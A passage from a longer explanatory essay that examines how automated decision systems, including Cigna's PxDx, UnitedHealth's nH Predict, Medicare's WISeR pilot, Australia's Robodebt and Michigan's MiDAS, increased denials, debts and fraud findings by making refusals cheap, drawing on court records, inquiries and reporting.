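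Insurers refused only 1 to 2 per cent of requests for prior authorisation in the late 1980s, according to an estimate cited in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Reviewers at the time mostly negotiated with the patient's doctor. In 2022, private Medicare plans refused 7.4 per cent of more than 46 million requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the patients and treatments were different. Insurers could hardly have handled that many requests a year without computers.

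### PxDx

More than a decade ago, Cigna removed most of the work of denying a claim with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on cutting costs, led the team that built it. The team listed the tests and treatments that Cigna would accept for each diagnosis. The software marks a claim for denial when the procedure isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis. A medical director then signs a batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.

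PxDx does simple matching. It doesn't use machine learning or estimate how likely a patient is to need the test. A clerk with a printed table could do the same work more slowly.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over two months, one colleague denied more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same period, three people signed most of the denials.

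Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, rejected the idea that the company had built the system to approve claims: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't." Cigna also said it was incorrect that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain what the doctors do examine. It added that the reviews don't stop anyone from getting care because they happen after treatment, but a patient who has to pay for one test may well avoid the next.

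The table shows how much time doctors would need to review 300,000 denials at different speeds. A full-time doctor here means one who spends eight hours a day reviewing denials on each of the 40 working days in two months.

| Time per denial | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | A third of one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 234 |

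The busiest medical director's 121,000 denials took about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or an hour per working day. If she had spent the other seven hours of each day reading files at five minutes each, she would have finished about 3,400, less than 3 per cent of the total. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could probably have spent several minutes, but this doctor had too many cases to read properly, however conscientious she was. Muney said that manual reviews would require hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

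### Claims that nobody used to read

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to PxDx. The test takes about an hour, costs a few hundred dollars and can help detect nerve damage from diabetes. Cigna was then paying every claim for it without looking at the file. In a presentation, the company estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test despite acknowledging in the presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

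Each denial saved Cigna about $135, less than the few hundred dollars an ordinary medical review could cost. Cigna would probably have lost money by refusing these claims after ordinary reviews, but PxDx made refusing them profitable.

The Cigna case is strong evidence that making a decision cheaper can make people act more often. Before automation, Cigna paid for these nerve tests without considering them, because reading the files wasn't worth the money. The cost of a decision therefore produced restraint without any deliberation, which differs from the usual account, in which a person who has to think about a case finds reasons to hold back.

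It is harder to say how many of the new denials were wrong. Muney said PxDx targeted care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful. An insurer that pays every bill unread will pay for some useless tests, and everyone who pays premiums shares that expense. But a table of diagnoses leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

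One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose own doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records, so in this case a slower review by the same company didn't correct the mistake.

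Some executives had worried that such fast denials might be illegal, but Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members sued in California in 2023, arguing that PxDx violates a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. That case was still open in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

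### Predicting how long a patient needs care

The cost of a medical review deters insurers from denying a claim only when the claim is small. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital, cost Medicare about $14,650. Thirty days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907. An insurer that sends a patient home instead saves nearly $13,000, so even a $500 review would hardly discourage it. If software makes insurers refuse more of these stays, the reason must be something other than the doctors' time it saves.

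Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The insurer must cover nearly everything traditional Medicare covers, but keeps what it doesn't spend.

UnitedHealthcare is the largest of these insurers. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth and its algorithm, nH Predict, in 2020. The algorithm compares a patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. For one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, before the purchase, it predicted 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

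The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle the year before. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because of the algorithm. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth knew that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals against such denials, and kept denying claims because only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

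No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. According to Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

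The evidence that naviHealth pressured its staff is better. Potter cites internal documents in which the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1 per cent is about four hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's average, anyone who gave one patient an extra week had to cut a week from other patients' stays to meet it.

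Under such a target, a case manager could safely follow the forecast but risked their job by deciding that a frail patient needed more time. By contrast, PxDx made claims easier to deny, but no one faced a penalty for approving them.

UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide whether to admit patients to facilities, and that any suggestion otherwise in a 2022 presentation was mistaken. The presentation describes a care coordinator using the algorithm "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital.

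### Denial rates before and after automation

The subcommittee obtained denial rates from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which runs the insurer Aetna. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care (facility care after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9 per cent in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its overall denial rate hardly changed, from 7.3 per cent in 2019 to 7.6 per cent in 2022.

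| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
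| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021. In 2022, the first full year of the arrangement, its denial rate for skilled nursing was nine times the 2019 rate. The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed, but its software can't be the whole explanation, because the rate had already nearly tripled in 2020, before the change. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and it refused a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. CVS did not start its own AI project to cut spending on nursing facilities until 2021, but in 2019 it already refused a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare did in 2022.

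Other things also changed in those years. In March 2020, the government relaxed some rules on admission to these facilities because of the Covid pandemic, and some insurers temporarily suspended prior authorisation. UnitedHealthcare expanded its home care business, and said that patients and families had come to prefer recovering at home. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for weeks, rose from 39.9 per cent in 2020 to 61.4 per cent in 2022. The subcommittee linked this rise to training sessions that stressed how expensive these hospitals were, and found no evidence that software had caused it. The training may explain less than the subcommittee suggested, because the rate had been 57.3 per cent in 2019 and most of the rise could be a return to normal.

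UnitedHealthcare also tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. According to the minutes of an April 2021 meeting, reviews became faster and denials increased, as critics of automation would expect. The explanation in the minutes is that the original reviewers had missed evidence against the requests. If so, better information caused the increase, and the extra denials were justified. UnitedHealthcare had an interest in believing this, and outside doctors would have to read a sample of the extra denials to check it.

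Insurers had a strong financial motive to deny care with or without software. In 2022, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient care across all its plans had saved it $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. Earlier that year, CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". All three insurers said that their software could only approve requests and that people made the final decision on any refusal. That may be true, but savings of $11,000 per denial would far exceed the cost of having a person make the decision.

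### What a successful appeal shows

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the appealed ones. But the patients who appeal aren't a random sample, and some doctors win by sending a document they left out the first time.

By the lawsuit's figures, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. The appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. To say nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" is therefore misleading. The 0.2 per cent appeal rate is also doubtful. PBS News Hour reports the same rate for more than 49 million denials by insurers in 2021, but patients in Medicare Advantage appeal far more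 often.

The government's health inspector general reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. It found that 13 per cent of the refused requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 people or their doctors that year.

More than 80 per cent of appeals can succeed even if only 13 per cent of all denials are wrong. Of every 1,000 denials in 2023, about 120 led to an appeal, and at least 96 of those appeals succeeded. If 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, the same rate as in 2019, and every reversal corrected a real mistake, then at most 34 of the 880 denials that nobody appealed were wrong, or about 4 per cent.

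The two figures come from different years, and some reversals may have gone to patients who didn't meet the rules, so the figures don't show that appeals fix most mistakes. The inspector general's sample also dates from before UnitedHealthcare gave its post-acute care to naviHealth. Reviewing a sample of the company's 2022 denials in the same way would help auditors tell whether the additional denials came from lost restraint or better information.

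Software removed most of the effort of refusing a claim, but patients still had to work to contest a denial. Cigna expected them to appeal only 5 per cent of PxDx denials. Howrigon described the reasoning from the insurer's point of view: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" For a bill of a few hundred dollars, many people pay rather than spend months arguing.

### Laws that require a doctor

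Several states have responded by requiring a person to make the decision. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can still use AI, but it has to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients. Washington, Texas and Arizona also prohibit denials by AI alone, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. Arizona's law also requires medical directors to use independent judgment rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

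There is little evidence yet on whether these laws have reduced wrongful denials. PxDx is a reason for doubt, because Cigna's denials already had a doctor's signature, and many states already required the doctor to review the claim. A law that only requires human sign-off would have changed nothing there. Rules requiring independent judgment could do more if regulators enforce them, though reviewers often defer to software even when they have time to disagree. Regulators could start with the monthly scorecards Cigna sends its medical directors, because a doctor who has signed 60,000 denials in a month can't have read the files.

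State laws also mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use AI to help predict the length of a patient's stay but that decisions had to reflect the individual patient's circumstances. The subcommittee complained that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the decision.

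### Medicare tries it too

On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed advance approval. The pilot, WISeR, covers more than a dozen procedures in six states, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. There is a reasonable case for checking some of them. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that spending per person on skin substitutes ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, probably not only because patients' needs differed.

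Private companies review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS bases the payment on what Medicare usually spends on the procedure in that region, and pays nothing for a denial that is later overturned.

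This last rule gives the companies a reason to avoid wrongful denials, but only if someone contests them. If a company wrongly refused 100 requests and doctors challenged 12, roughly the rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage, it would lose its payment for at most those 12. Doctors may resubmit WISeR requests more often than they appeal Medicare Advantage denials. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can expel those that make too many mistakes, according to Warren County, New Jersey. However, EFF, the digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

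The early results suggest that a required human review can matter. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 per cent after physicians reviewed them. Of every 100 requests, 38 failed at first and 22 of those later succeeded. Some may have succeeded because the patient's doctor sent more information, but a reviewer who signed denials in batches would not have approved them. The final approval rate was still below the 92 per cent that AASM cites for Medicare Advantage nationally, which isn't surprising, since CMS chose procedures it suspected of waste.

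Other states look worse. EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington, refused more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson points out that such letters don't prove patients lost care they needed.

A reversed denial can still do harm by delaying treatment. Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired mailman with severe back pain who needed a steroid injection. The WISeR reviewers refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. In the meantime he couldn't drive or leave the house. The pilot may make it easier to refuse treatment, but it has also made treatment harder to provide. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were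 taking four to eight weeks to get approved, and hospitals had hired staff to handle the paperwork.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. An engineer who spoke anonymously to Think Global Health said that the pilot's AI performs much like the text-analysis software that insurers have used for decades. He also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which seems to conflict with rules that leave the reviews to the companies. Some of the delays had ordinary causes, such as an online portal in Ohio that opened more than a month late.

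In July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal of the pilot. The law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December, and a House committee has approved a bill that would ban federal spending on it. If the pilot survives, it could run through 2031, and CMS may extend it to more regions and services. The head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, says CMS tracks denial rates across the whole pilot, so the agency could publish them, along with the time clinicians spend on each denial.

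## Australia's automated welfare debts

Cigna automated the refusal of bills it had previously paid without reading. Australia's government did something similar with old welfare payments, most of which had been too expensive to check. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme journalists nicknamed Robodebt, it told hundreds of thousands of people that they had been overpaid and had to repay some of the money. It based these claims on a calculation that couldn't show whether someone had been overpaid.

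The officials behind the scheme had to answer to a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, which collected their emails and questioned them in public. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reprints most of the overview from the commission's final report.

### How officers used to check a payment

Australians who work while claiming benefits must report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits through its Centrelink program, began comparing these reports with tax records in 2004. Glenn (2017), then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how this worked in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies.

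Computers found about 300,000 mismatches a year. The department ranked them by risk and gave roughly the top 20,000 to its compliance officers. An officer read the file and asked the recipient to explain the difference. If the person still seemed to have been overpaid, the officer sent a legal notice demanding payslips or similar proof. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Only then did the officer enter the pay for each fortnight into a calculator and decide whether the person owed anything.

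Officers could also use income averaging, which spreads a person's annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights. But the department's guidelines allowed this only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

The department left the other 280,000 or so mismatches alone because it couldn't afford the staff to investigate them. This limit protected people who had done nothing wrong, along with some who had been overpaid.

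### How averaging invents a debt

Under Robodebt, the software sent a letter to everyone with a mismatch dating back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. It gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. If they didn't respond to the letter or a reminder, the software averaged the employer's figure over the period of employment and recalculated the benefit. If the result was lower than what the person had received, it issued a debt notice, often with a 10 per cent penalty. The department could then take the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

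Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, which is A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight that she was on benefits.

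Under simplified rules, her benefit would be A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$500, but an income of A$1,000 would have reduced that to A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although she actually owes nothing.

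If the employer had reported that she left in December, the software would have averaged her pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more exact than the financial year. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes someone who worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit. The department averaged that person's pay over the whole year. Even exact dates wouldn't have protected many casual workers, because about 53 per cent of them had pay that varied from one pay period to the next in 2014.

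Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that someone with no income gets help when they need it. Averaging income over a longer period can't show what a person earned in a given fortnight unless their pay was steady.

### How many debts, and how many were wrong?

From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, according to the Royal Commission. Its officers used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year. It planned about 783,000 reviews for the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times the earlier annual number.

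Averaging also went from a last resort to the usual method. By 27 January 2017, the department had used it to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The department could have expected this, because in a 2015 pilot only about 40 per cent of people had made contact after the first letter.

A Senate committee later estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the government had claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people. Nobody knows how much of this they owed, because the government cancelled every debt based on averaging without working out the correct amounts.

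Glenn was satisfied with the accuracy of the debts, given the information the department had. About 20 per cent of the people the department contacted turned out to owe nothing, roughly the same share as under the old system. This should have worried him, because the old reviews were limited to the most suspicious cases. The new ones covered far weaker cases, so the share of people cleared should have risen. It probably stayed the same because the software issued debts to people who never replied. The figure also counts people as debtors even if their debts later shrank by more than three quarters, as happened in several of the complaints Glenn investigated.

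| Person | First debt | After reassessment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | Nothing | Software averaged her pay over a year, though she had left the job in November |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 | She couldn't work out how to correct the fortnightly figures |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | Nothing | He confirmed the annual total, not knowing that the software would average it |
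| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | Letters went to an online account she used only for health insurance |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | She had payslips but couldn't see how to enter the details |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | Letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas |

These six debts fell from a total of about A$20,600 to A$1,700. People who complain to an ombudsman aren't typical, and four of the six did owe something. But the department couldn't say what was typical, because it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

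A careful officer could have found in Centrelink's own files that Ms H had left her job, because Centrelink had phoned or written to her employer in December 2010 and confirmed it. However, a human compliance officer also got her case wrong, deciding in November 2016, after she had sent in her evidence, that she had worked there all year. The department didn't cancel the debt until January.

### The work moved to the recipients

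Glenn points out that Robodebt moved the work of finding out what people had earned from the department to the recipients, who had no power to demand records from an employer. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking for details that were five or six years old. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want to ask a former boss for help or reveal that they had been on benefits.

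The department also made it hard to get help. The Royal Commission found that staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to force people to respond online. One man, Mr J, spent about 97 minutes on three phone calls about a debt of A$92.28, then visited an office, where the website kept crashing. The department eventually removed the debt but refused him compensation, saying he had suffered no financial loss.

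If 40 per cent of the people in the 783,000 planned reviews had replied, and each had spent three hours finding and entering records, they would have done about 940,000 hours of unpaid work, a year's work for more than 500 full-time staff. The three hours are a guess, and Ms M, who contacted Centrelink at least eight times in three months, must have spent much longer.

Ms C told the minister that she had lost a job because of the stress and that she had had suicidal thoughts. People have also blamed the scheme for contributing to several suicides, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed, royal commission hears* (2023).

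Robodebt was harsher than Cigna's system on people who did nothing. Welfare recipients who did not respond could lose money they already had, while patients who did not appeal a denied claim did not get money from Cigna.

Some of the work still came back to the department, which had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff because so many people needed help. By September 2019, the department had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, most of which it later had to return.

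### Officials who could have stopped it

Under the old system, a compliance officer who thought a debt was false could choose not to claim it, but Robodebt could raise the debt without the officer's agreement. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* recounts that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned her department in 2017 that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". She retired that July with her warnings unheeded, The Canberra Times reports. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed debts, told the Royal Commission that the files no longer showed how a debt had arisen and that staff got no training in reviewing averaged debts, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023).

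Senior officials, by contrast, had the authority to stop the scheme and were repeatedly warned that it was unlawful. The table is based on the Royal Commission's account. Social Services, a separate department from Human Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services tells ministers in February 2015 that the law must change, but by March the cabinet proposal says it needn't |
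| December 2016 | Welfare groups and journalists describe false debts | Ministers defend the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman asks whether averaging is legal | Social Services gives him a false explanation of the 2014 advice |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz says in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Social Services never has the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for a debt that a recipient has challenged in court | Human Services recalculates her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, and seeks further advice |
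| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General says that averages alone can't prove a debt | The government stops relying on them in November |

Members of a federal tribunal also overturned debts because averaging didn't prove that people owed them. Human Services corrected those debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

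Robodebt therefore removed deliberation about individual cases, but its leaders had nearly five years to think about the scheme itself. More time at the start might have helped. An official named Collins testified that on 8 December 2014 staff were still changing the process they planned to test, and that they had a draft policy proposal two days later. She called this "very rushed", though she said she hadn't been worried about the law in particular. But haste can't explain what officials did in 2017 or 2018.

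Blame is a better explanation, because so many people could treat the scheme as someone else's problem. Paul McBride, a senior Social Services official who had advised against averaging in 2014, insisted it was "not his responsibility" to stop it, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was 'double-crossed' on legality of robodebt* (2023). Once the scheme was running, fear of blame also encouraged some officials to let the harm continue, because admitting that averaging was unlawful would have meant admitting that they had ignored or hidden the 2014 advice.

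The officials were in much the same position as the participants in the dice experiments who set a dial once instead of telling many separate lies. By approving the averaging rule, they in effect decided hundreds of thousands of cases on poor evidence, without anyone having to look at those cases.

### Could it have happened without the software?

The government tried the policy before the software was ready. From July 2015, compliance officers did by hand what the online system would later automate. They no longer asked employers for payroll records, and if a recipient didn't answer, they averaged the annual figure. The department put 100,000 cases through this process, five times as many as it used to handle in a year.

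So the new rules on evidence could increase the number of cases even without the new software, although the department may also have used more staff. The software was then supposed to raise the number from 100,000 to 783,000, nearly eight times as many. The 783,000 was only a plan, but the comparison suggests both the rules and the software mattered a great deal.

The rules were a deliberate policy. The government had promised to control spending, and it expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials could instead have automated the old approach by having the software write to employers, but someone would have had to process the replies. In a case study, Roger Clarke describes the scheme's purpose as saving labour costs as well as recovering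 more money.

But the policy would have been much less attractive without software. The Royal Commission says keeping staff out of most cases was critical to the predicted savings. Reviewing 783,000 cases by hand, even with the weaker rules, would have taken nearly eight times the work of the 2015–16 program. Each extra case was also likely to bring in less money, because officers had already investigated the 20,000 or so most promising cases from each year.

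We would expect this from the earlier fraud example, when an agency that takes its strongest cases first can suddenly pursue weak ones. The software made weak cases practical to pursue but did not improve the evidence, since the department had been receiving the same tax data for years. If the department had kept its old standard of proof, it could have used the software to find more real overpayments without inventing debts.

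Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that the need for staff time had restrained the government, but weaker evidence that the officers' consciences had. The officers who averaged incomes by hand in 2015–16 apparently did as they were told. They may have prevented some mistakes, because everyone who replied that year spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. Australia never measured how much difference this made, but auditors in Michigan later compared fully automated fraud findings with partly human ones.

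### Refunds, findings and new rules

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel all debts based on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission puts the total written off at A$1.751 billion. That figure probably includes the refunds, because the Senate committee's estimate of all the illegitimate debts was slightly lower. In November 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, and in 2022 it dropped the debts of another 197,000 people whose cases were still under review. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the class action's lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

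The officials faced consequences much later, and most were mild. The Public Service Commissioner's inquiry ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The finding about Wilson weakens Glenn's report as evidence that the scheme was lawful, but not as evidence of how it treated people.

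The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because key admissions they had made would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. The Royal Commission had criticised him for not asking why the need for a new law had disappeared from the proposal. Morrison said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the new findings cleared him of misleading cabinet.

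The law on automated decisions has changed less than the Royal Commission wanted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear way to seek review and published algorithms that independent experts can check. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle, but promised only to consider acting on these two, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. It requires organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in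 their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

The government has done more to change how officials advise ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process. These require a new proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question. In 2015 such a rule would have put the lawyers' warning in front of the cabinet committee, which was considering 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. An official willing to mislead colleagues, as Withnell was, might still have found a way around the rule.

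## Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to find that people had deliberately cheated, a more serious accusation than the overpayments alleged under Australia's automated welfare system. The agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, it let the system decide fraud cases, many without any person involved. The agency later reviewed these findings and published separate reversal rates for those the computer had made and those an investigator had handled. Comparing the two rates gives a rough measure of what the investigators added.

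### How silence became fraud

In Michigan, fraud means an overpayment caused by an intentional false statement or omission. MiDAS could not judge intent. It followed "logic trees", or fixed if-then rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits people had claimed. If an employer didn't report pay for each of the 13 weeks, the software averaged the quarter's total across them, much as Australia's software did with annual pay.

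When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. MiDAS found fraud if the person chose "I needed the money" or said that somebody else had filed or reported for them, even if they denied any intent. It also found fraud if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

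Many people had little chance of replying. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it sent notices to people who had stopped claiming benefits long ago and had no reason to check their online accounts. They received emails with a request to look at their account but no mention of fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the system kept sending mail to the same address.

The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and usually four times for anything larger, plus interest of 1 per cent a month. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, the state could seize their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

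One claimant, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which suggests that the software had averaged her pay. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay an $18,824 penalty. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement and may have been guilty, but an average of her pay couldn't have proved it.

Grant Bauserman's case is clearer. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

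### Staff who didn't like finding fraud

Before MiDAS was introduced, CSG Government Solutions, a consultant that helped plan the system, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive.

This is unusually direct evidence that a personal cost was restraining people and that someone wanted to remove it. The reluctance also made sense, since a fivefold bill should require better evidence than a simple repayment. But the evidence doesn't show that the staff had spared the right people. An examiner who dislikes punishing anyone may also excuse a claimant who plainly lied.

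The court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* describes CSG's proposal, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. An examiner who disagreed with the system would need a manager's approval. This would have made disagreeing harder than agreeing, so even this human review would have discouraged examiners from clearing people.

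The consultants also wanted the questionnaire to offer fewer innocent answers and to state the accusation more clearly. The agency's new form offered answers that the software could process, but it didn't state the accusation more clearly. It also dropped the old form's warning that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud.

### The reversal rates

The first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 findings made by the computer. The agency concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, weren't fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), an analysis for the state House of Representatives, also gives an error rate of 93 per cent in more than 22,000 cases.

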